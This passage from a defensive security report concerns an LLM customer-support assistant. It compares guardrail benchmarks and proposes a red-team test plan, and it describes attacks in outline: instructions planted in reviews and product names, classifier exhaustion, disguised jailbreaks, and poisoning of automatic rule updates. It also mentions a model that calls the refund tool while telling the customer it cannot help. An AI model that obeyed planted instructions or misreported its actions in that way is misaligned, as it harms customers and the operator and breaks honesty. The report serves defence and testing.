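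A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents scores 7.5. A risk with the worst possible incident record can beat that only if voters give it more than 6.7. The project leads chose this balance so that one noisy year of data wouldn't outweigh practitioners' votes. The data still moved misinformation up two places to seventh, because it ranked near the top on incidents despite ranking near the bottom in the vote.

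The blogger Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) explains another way to set priorities, based on a diagram in the document that arranges the risks in three rings. Attacks move inwards from entry points such as prompt injection, through amplifiers such as excessive agency, to the final impacts. Defenders first decide which impact their system can't tolerate, then work outwards. Eric concludes that there is no standard answer to which of the ten risks an operator should fix first, which fits the difference between the shop and the museum.

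DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) names the three impacts at the centre of the diagram as data theft, excessive use of resources and misinformation. A wrongful refund doesn't fit any of them well, so the shop can't copy that part of the diagram either. The list covers only models used as a component of an application. For models with tools and memory, the project leads refer readers to their separate list for agents. The support assistant falls partly under both lists.

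### Does prompt injection deserve first place?

Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had relied on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases.

This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to the disclosure of sensitive information, which security teams work hard to prevent too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the votes and the incidents matched closely for that risk. The explanation is also hard to disprove if few incidents are taken as evidence of good defences and many would be taken as evidence of danger. A fair test would compare well-defended services with poorly defended ones. If defences explain the low count, injection incidents should be much more common in the poorly defended services.

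Voters may overrate injection. It has topped the list three times in a row, so they expect to see it there. Companies that sell AI security products also sponsor the project.

The way OWASP sorts incidents could also lower the injection count. Injection is a technique, while several other entries describe what an attacker achieves with it. If a classifier files a case like the EchoLeak email under disclosure, the injection count falls even though no defence worked.

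Tests leave little doubt that injection works against many systems when attackers persist, but they can't measure how often attackers try it or how much they take. Injection's first-place ranking is therefore a reasonable warning about how models fail, but weak evidence about losses. The case for prioritising excessive agency is stronger because the votes and the incidents agree. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says companies can use this agreement to decide where to start. Zenity sells security for AI agents and may benefit from that advice, but the shop's refund calculation also favours limiting tools early.

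### Countermind checked against its own goals

The shop took much of its checklist from Countermind's threat table. Countermind names the same four goals as the shop, but a published design can name the right goals and still lack a control for one of them.

Its outermost control is a message authentication code. The customer's app and the server share a secret key *k*, and the app attaches a tag to each message *m*:

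tag = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a tag from a message and a secret key, and nobody can feasibly compute the tag without the key. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Each message also carries a single-use number and an expiry time, so an eavesdropper can't resend it.

A valid tag shows that someone with the key sent the text and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the text is harmless. A customer who types a jailbreak into the shop's own app gets a valid tag for it. Schwarz assumes that attackers can't obtain the key, but an app that makes tags on a customer's phone needs access to a key, and the customer may be able to extract it or make the app tag whatever they like. Tagging would be more useful for messages from a courier's server, where the shop knows who holds the key.

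Schwarz also expects a strict list of permitted characters to stop attacks that hide text in unusual or invisible characters. But he describes the list as applying only to the wrapper around the message, so the message itself keeps every character the customer typed, including invisible ones.

Against jailbreak and hijacking, Countermind relies heavily on restricting the model's internal activations. At each step it replaces the internal state *y* with

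*y*′ = α*y* + (1 − α)*Py*

where *P* keeps only the part of the state that belongs to permitted subjects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. At α = 0 the model works only with the permitted part, which Schwarz acknowledges can make its answers worse. The shop can't do this to a model it rents, so it can only approximate the idea by withholding documents and tools.

The defences are weakest against denial of service. Schwarz describes no limit on tokens or spending in the five perimeter modules, the activation control, the learning component or the sandbox for images and video. Rejecting malformed messages early saves a little money, but an attacker can still send well-formed requests for very long answers.

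Countermind's "soft lock" gives suspicious users a reduced reply. This could cut costs, but only if it acts before the model runs, as in Schwarz's pseudocode. In his written description, it replaces the model's finished answer, which the shop has already paid for. The sandbox adds costs because it examines uploaded videos frame by frame. A shop that adopted Countermind would still need the token budgets described under cost.

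### Failing open or closed

Every check needs a rule for what happens when it can't reach a verdict. A check that fails open lets the request continue, and one that fails closed stops it.

Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that planted text can exhaust a classifier that reasons at length, and that a strict token limit then forces a choice between letting attacks through and denying service to legitimate users. Let *b* be the share of attacks that exhaust the check and *m* the share it misses when it does finish. A system that fails open lets through

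*b* + (1 − *b*) · *m*

With *b* at 50% and *m* at 3%, 51.5% of attacks get through. Failing closed reduces that to 1.5%, but every exhausted check then blocks a conversation, including those of honest customers who happened to retrieve the planted text. An operator who estimates *b* from accidental failures will set it far too low.

A classifier that only gives a score is harder to exhaust than one that reasons, since the compute it uses depends mainly on the length of the text. The reasoning classifier is better at judging context, such as whether a refund follows from what the customer asked. The shop could use both in the two-stage arrangement described for jailbreaks, with a token limit on the reasoning classifier. It should check the account's budget before either runs and charge the classifier's cost to that budget.

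Whether a request is blocked or allowed when a check fails should depend on what the request could do. Refunds and emails should fail closed, because a customer can wait for a refund or use the web form. Permission checks should also fail closed, with retrieval falling back to public articles. An answer that uses only public articles can fail open if the tools are off and the output cap still applies. A little legal advice might then get through, but customers could still get an answer about opening hours when a classifier is busy. Failing closed makes more sense for the museum's chatbot, where a forbidden answer may be the largest loss.

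If the budget counter breaks, failing closed takes the assistant offline for everyone, while failing open leaves the provider's cap as the only limit. A small emergency allowance for the whole service would keep the assistant running for an hour or so while staff repair the counter.

### Turning blocks against honest customers

An attacker can also exploit a defence that works. They might write a review containing text that the filter always blocks, so that every customer whose question retrieves the review gets a refusal. The shop can keep the service running by removing the blocked passage and answering from the rest. Refusing the whole answer is safer if the attacker has spread an instruction over several reviews. Removing the passage is the better default for the shop because the checks on tools still apply, and staff can look for other reviews by the same author.

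The refund alarm has the same weakness. Someone who can trigger ten suspicious refunds can switch off refunds for all customers. The shop could first suspend only conversations that used the suspect passage or accounts, and then the whole tool after 30 refunds. That would make it harder for an attacker to switch off refunds for everyone, but would raise the largest loss from $500 to $1,500.

Automatic penalties can affect customers even when there is no attacker. Countermind rejects messages whose timestamp is more than 60 seconds from the server's time. In its pseudocode, a failed integrity check lowers the session's trust score by 0.5, and the soft lock starts when the score falls below 0.4. A customer with a score of 0.8 whose phone clock is two minutes slow could therefore drop to 0.3 and get a reduced service after one message. Countermind provides for human review of such mistakes,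 but the customer has to wait for it.

Countermind also updates its rules automatically from the attacks it observes. This lets it respond faster than staff could, but attackers can influence what it learns. If they include "cracked kettle" in hundreds of obvious attacks, it might start blocking genuine complaints about cracked kettles. A second component can reject changes that break fixed safety principles, but a rule that blocks kettle complaints may not break any of them. The shop could let software generate new rules and have a person test them on a sample of legitimate messages before they take effect.

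### Logs, caches and refusals

Full logs help staff trace a wrongful refund to the planted review and link conversations from the same attacker. They also copy customers' addresses, orders and complaints to a second place, where the document store's permissions don't apply. Countermind proposes an append-only log of every request, which makes it hard for an intruder to hide evidence. But it also proposes deleting raw files immediately after processing and keeping only anonymised details or hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) long term.

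The shop could keep message text for 30 days in a separate, encrypted store and put only tool calls, passage numbers and verdicts in the permanent log. It would then lose the wording of attacks more than 30 days old. Plain hashes are not enough to hide personal data, because someone who hashes every address in a town can find the one that matches.

The security layer also needs a rule for when it can't write to the log. For images and other non-text inputs, Countermind blocks the request, so an attacker who fills the disk could stop the service. The shop should block a refund if the software can't record it, since the limit per order depends on that record. An ordinary answer can still go out, with an alert to staff.

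Sharing a cache between customers also involves a choice between saving money and protecting their data. Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions make up 2,000 of a run's 5,000 input tokens, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. Sharing the cached prompt and descriptions saves about 0.7 cents of the 2.6-cent run. Sharing text that contains a customer's orders would save little more, because those orders rarely recur in other conversations, and it would expose them to the timing attack described under data disclosure. The shop should therefore share only text that is the same for everyone.

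Detailed refusals help honest customers correct a wrong order number or learn that a larger refund needs a member of staff, but they also show attackers which part of a message to change. The risk depends on the check. Rewording won't get past a rule that compares the amount with the order database, and an attacking model that could read ScopeGate's reasons still failed every time. A classifier can fail on a new wording, so its refusals should all be the same. Some exact rules also need vague refusals. For example, a refusal from the order lookup shouldn't reveal whether an order number exists.

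The table lists the goals in the order of their largest loss before the shop restricts its tools.

| Goal | Asset | Main control | Point of enforcement | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Customers' orders and tickets | Permission check based on the signed-in account; fixed destinations for data | Before retrieval, inside the order lookup, and where answers and emails leave | Wrong permissions; personal details copied into public articles |
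| Instruction hijacking | Refunds and outgoing email | Check against the shop's records; limit per order; automatic suspension | Refund and email software | Permitted actions that the customer didn't request; misleading text in answers |
| Cost-based denial of service | Provider budget and response time | Output cap; budgets per task, account and hour | Security layer, before each run of a classifier or the model | Large groups of accounts; honest customers who reach a limit |
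| Jailbreak | Control over what the service is used for | Provider's training; classifier that reads the answer with the conversation | Provider's model, then the security layer before the customer sees the answer | New disguises; requests spread over many conversations |

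## Testing the defence against each goal

The shop has chosen a main control for each goal and must now test whether they work. Testers should count the outcomes that the threat model defines as successful attacks, not the hostile messages that the security layer fails to block.

### A measure for each goal

| Goal | Measure | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Forbidden answers that reach the customer, per forbidden request | Answers that the layer blocked |
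| Instruction hijacking | Unauthorised tool calls executed, and planted phrases that other customers see, per attack | Calls that the refund software declined |
| Data disclosure | Different protected facts recovered per query | Repeats, and facts the account may read |
| Cost-based denial of service | Cost of an attacking request divided by the cost of an ordinary one | Nothing |

Suppose testers plant 200 invented facts in other customers' tickets and recover 12 of them with 1,000 queries. That is 0.012 facts per query, so an account limited to 200 queries a day would collect 2.4 facts a day. Testers should also report the number of queries, because the rate falls as the attacker runs out of new facts to find.

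The 60,000-token answer cost 55 times as much as an ordinary one, and capping output at 2,000 tokens reduced that to 2.4 times. These ratios show how well the cap works, but the shop set its threshold in dollars, so testers should also record how much one account can spend in a day.

Pooling the four goals into one attack success rate can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks, most of them jailbreaks because those are easy to collect. If the defence blocks nearly all the jailbreaks, the pooled rate can be low even when every cost-based denial-of-service attack succeeds.

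| Goal | Attacks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Instruction hijacking | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Data disclosure | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Cost-based denial of service | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All goals together | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Every cost attack succeeded, yet the pooled attack success rate of 2% sounds reassuring. If the testers added another 900 jailbreaks with the same results, the pooled rate would fall to 1.5% even though the defence had not improved.

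A single success rate can be misleading even within one goal. Of the 28 surveys and benchmarks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 judged jailbreak attacks by success rate alone. In their tests on a small Llama model, Llama Guard cut the success rate of two attacks to zero but left that of two others unchanged. Both of the unaffected attacks use another language model to write and refine the prompts. The shop should therefore report results for each class of attack as well as for each goal.

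### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 0.1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. This follows from the formula used earlier for the attacker's query budget, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on each try and *k* is the number of tries. One account limited to 200 questions a day could make those tries in five days. Attackers would average one success each, but some would get several and others none, so the chance of at least one success is below 100%.

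The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This isn't true if some requests are vulnerable and others are not. Suppose half of the forbidden requests succeed on 0.2% of tries and the other half never do. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries at a randomly chosen request succeeds is now only 43%.

Xu and colleagues give some evidence that requests differ in this way. They tried each of 13 attacks ten times on each of 12 forbidden questions. In 88 of the 156 combinations, all ten tries had the same result. Ten tries are too few to distinguish an impossible attack from one that works 1% of the time, which would fail all ten tries 90% of the time. But an attack that always succeeds on one question and never on another doesn't have a single success rate.

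Tries are also not independent if the attacker learns from refusals, or if the assistant returns the same cached answer to a repeated question. Testers should therefore measure and report the share of attacks that have succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, rather than calculate the later figures from the first.

### No successes in 300 tries

If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no successes therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For larger numbers of tries, the highest rate still allowed is roughly

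3 / *n*

where *n* is the number of tries. The shop would need about 3,000 tries without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

A rate of 1% would be serious. An attacker with one account and 200 questions would succeed within a day 87% of the time.

The limit holds only if the tries are independent and resemble the attacks the shop will face. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of filters, uses one collection of 9,069 prompts that are all disguised versions of eleven requests, one of which is harmless. A filter that recognises the subject of one request may catch hundreds of its disguises, so 9,069 such prompts are much weaker evidence than 9,069 unrelated ones.

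These statistics suit the model and the classifiers, whose mistakes are hard to predict. The refund software applies exact rules, so repeating the same forbidden refund 300 times would teach the testers almost nothing. They should instead try each way of breaking a rule, such as requesting a refund on someone else's order, asking for one cent over the limit, entering a negative amount, or sending two simultaneous requests for the same kettle.

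### How many blocks are correct

A filter with low error rates can still block more legitimate requests than hostile ones when hostile requests are rare. If the assistant receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are hostile, a filter that catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones will block 950 hostile requests and 4,995 legitimate ones.

| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
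|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Allowed | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |

Only about 16% of the blocks are correct. Staff who review them will find about five honest customers for every attacker.

If *h* is the hostile share of requests, *d* the share of hostile requests that the filter catches and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*h* · *d* / ( *h* · *d* + (1 − *h*) · *f* )

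Catching every attack would raise this share only from 16% to 17%. Lowering the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

An assumed false-block rate of 0.5% is within the range of published results. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Meta's Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. But the rate depends heavily on the prompts. Yin and colleagues measured 5.3% for Llama Guard 4 on a different set.

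### The Palit benchmark

In 2025, Palit and Woods published an early comparison of LLM security products. They could test only 7 of the 13 products they identified, mainly because several makers of closed-source products did not take part. Their benchmark has 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious, aimed at four fictional services, including a personal finance chatbot and a tool that turns questions into database commands. They wrote some of the attacks by hand and generated others with three attack programs. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each prompt as malicious or harmless.

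The table gives the results for prompts sent to the products without the service's system prompt. One product, LangKit, has two separate scanners.

| Product | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as classifier | 93.9% | 43.8% | 0.35 |
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | 29.33 |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 2.94 |
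| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.07 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.35 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| LangKit similarity scanner | 21.8% | 9.9% | 0.04 |
| LangKit canary scanner | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.61 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy, at 84.8%, because three-quarters of the prompts were malicious and it tended to classify prompts as malicious. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 75.8%, higher than Lakera Guard's 60.8%. Palit and Woods point this out and consider the false alarms of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Rebuff too frequent for practical use.

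The mix of prompts also makes the products look better than they would if attacks were rare. In this test, 96.4% of the prompts Lakera Guard flagged were hostile. With the same error rates and attacks making up only 0.1% of requests, fewer than 1% of the prompts it flagged would be hostile.

The way an operator connects a product can also change its results. When the researchers put the service's system prompt in front of each message, Lakera Guard detected 70.9% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose to 14.0%. LLM Guard's false-alarm rate tripled to 36.3%, and its detection rate fell slightly.

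The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because the products have changed. It had only 121 harmless prompts, and its attacks came from researchers' methods rather than records of real attacks. It measured only whether a product flagged a prompt, not whether a refund went through or how much an answer cost.

### Newer comparisons

In 2026, Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells such products, tested 33 filters from 17 developers. The filters included specialised classifiers and general language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Qwen3Guard was the best specialised classifier on plainly worded harmful requests. It detected 94.9% of them, flagged none of the harmless requests, and took 0.19 seconds per prompt.

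Jailbreaks were harder for Lakera Guard, which detected 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the same collections. Many of those harmless prompts were written to look like jailbreaks, such as an ordinary question in code, and blocking them counted as a mistake. The shop might not mind blocking them, since few customers write their questions in code. It would mind if the filter also flagged angry or badly spelled complaints, which this test doesn't measure.

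Some disguises worked against nearly every filter. For example, when the researchers drew the request in large letters made of punctuation marks, 17 of the 19 filters they tested on jailbreaks detected fewer than half of the prompts. The comparison doesn't cover attacks spread over several messages, agents with tools, or real customers' traffic.

Tests of prompt injection filters give less consistent results. On two collections of injection prompts, Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard, a small open classifier, detected 92.1% and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts. But Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested PIGuard on text that tools return to an agent, and it flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, including a message confirming that a password had been updated.

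Liu compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions with instructions planted in them. AgentDojo, the simulated environment for testing defences against hijacking, returns records such as calendar entries and bank transactions. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu planted instructions in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

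The three detection columns below use a threshold at which each detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark. The last column uses the detector's default threshold and counts an AgentDojo task as stopped if the detector flags any harmless tool output in it.

| Detector | Detected in BIPIA | Detected in AgentDojo | Detected in τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
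| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA. Liu tested it on attacks that weren't in the training data, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing instructions it hadn't been trained on, so training on the attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new.

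Detectors that often flagged harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo also tended to do so in τ-bench, but their detection rates in the two benchmarks had no statistically significant relationship. The shop could therefore use Liu's results to rule out detectors that raise too many false alarms, then test the rest on its own order records. The exact rates may not carry over, because the study is a single-author preprint and real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones.

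### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is good at finding known weaknesses, such as vulnerability to a published attack on the shop's assistant. Running the same cases before and after a change also shows whether the change broke something. Fixed sets work particularly well for testing legitimate traffic, because honest customers don't rewrite their questions to get past a filter.

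Passing a fixed test is much weaker evidence of safety. The filter's developers may have trained it on the test, and the test's attacks don't change after a refusal. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could defeat defences that had done well against fixed attacks. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in his study as upper bounds.

In an adaptive test, the tester knows the defence, sees each response and decides what to try next. The tester might notice that the filter blocks a request in English, ask for the same answer as a table, and then spread the request over three messages. A program can do much of this work, with a language model proposing changes and software checking the results. The outcome still depends on the tester's skill and budget, so if an attack fails, a more skilled tester or one with a larger budget might still succeed.

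### A test plan for the support assistant

The shop should test a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. The copy needs the same model, system prompt, filter settings and permissions as the live service.

The testers, acting as the attacker, get ten accounts with one purchase each. Each account can ask 200 questions a day for five days, for a total of 10,000 requests. At 2.6 cents for an ordinary run, these would cost about $260, and the testers' time will probably cost more. The testers may also submit tickets, reviews and gift messages, and they know the system prompt and the filter's name and version.

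| Goal | Requests | Cases | How testers check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 3,000 | Requests that break the provider's or the shop's rules, in single messages and longer conversations | People and judge models read the answers that reached the customer |
| Instruction hijacking | 3,000 | Instructions typed in the chat or planted in tickets, reviews and gift messages | Software compares the refund and email logs with the order database and customers' requests, and searches answers for planted phrases |
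| Data disclosure | 3,000 | Questions about other customers, attempts to copy the store, and planted text that tries to send data out | Software searches answers, emails and web requests for invented facts, and people look for paraphrases |
| Cost-based denial of service | 1,000 | Long answers, long inputs, hard puzzles and loops of tool calls | Software adds up the provider's charges and measures other customers' waiting time |

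Three goals get 3,000 requests each because, if the tries were independent, zero successes would then mean the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The cost goal needs fewer requests because the testers are looking for the most expensive request and don't need to estimate how often a rare event happens. For each goal, the first 300 requests should come from a fixed set that the shop can reuse. The testers can adapt the rest.

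To test the filter on legitimate traffic, the shop could replay 10,000 past messages with personal details removed. If the filter wrongly blocks 50 of them, its false-block rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36% to 0.64%. Someone has to read the blocked messages, because a few may have been real attacks. The set should include difficult but legitimate cases, such as questions about customers' rights after 13 months or messages with a long email exchange pasted in. Testers should also run complete tasks with invented orders, because the assistant may reply politely but still be unable to refund a broken kettle.

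Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend measuring the added delay in normal use and under attack. Their measure, the increase in the 95th percentile, can miss a slow check that runs on only a few requests. If 3% of customers wait three seconds longer, the 95th percentile may hardly change, so the shop should record the 99th percentile too.

The testers need a stopping rule before they start. They could stop testing a goal as soon as they cause a wrongful refund or recover another customer's data, because the shop has to fix that fault anyway. If no attack succeeds, they continue until they have used the whole budget. After a fix, they restart the count with new attacks, since the shop may have built the fix around the old ones.

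Testers should not stop just because the last 300 attacks failed. If the true success rate were 1%, testers who continued until they saw 300 failures in a row would need about 1,900 attempts on average. Reporting only the last 300 would make a vulnerable system look secure.

Some later changes require a new test:

- A new tool requires tests of hijacking, of disclosure through the tool's arguments, and of cost, because it may start a loop.
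- A new data source requires tests of disclosure and planted instructions. A new field in the order record counts as a data source if an outsider can write in it.
- A new model requires tests of all four goals, because it may refuse, call tools and reason at different lengths from the old one.

The same applies to the filtering model. In the jailbreak tests by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 (12.5% vs. 15.9%) but also detected fewer attacks (86.4% vs. 90.5%). An operator that upgraded without testing might notice only the fall in complaints. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so the shop should run the fixed cases every week even if it has changed nothing itself.

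### Signs of a poor test

A test that relies on one judge model may repeat that model's mistakes thousands of times. Xu and colleagues compare the success rate according to human readers, α_h, with the rate according to the judge, α_j:

ΔASR = | α_h − α_j |

A small difference is necessary but not sufficient, because the judge's errors can cancel out. Suppose people find 20 jailbreaks among 100 answers and the judge also reports 20, but only ten are the same. ΔASR is zero, although the judge missed half of the jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues therefore also use Fleiss' kappa,

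κ = (*A* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

where *A* is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here the people and the judge agree on 80 answers and would agree on 68 by chance, so κ is about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give 1. The shop should have people label a sample of answers, including some that the judge considered harmless, and use a second judge from a different developer.

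The developer matters because models can have an advantage on text written by related models. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests and beat every other filter by a wide margin. However, an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test requests. After the researchers paraphrased those requests with a different model, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

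A vendor's test with no legitimate traffic is not enough to choose a filter, because a filter that blocks everything would pass it. If the shop bought such a filter, it would learn of the problem from customer complaints.

Testers can also mistake a polite refusal for safety. Schwarz proposes measuring how often the model correctly refuses unsafe requests, which is useful for forbidden content but can mislead when the model has tools. The model might call the refund tool and then tell the customer that it can't help with refunds. A judge that reads only the answer would record a successful defence, even though the refund log would show that the shop had paid.
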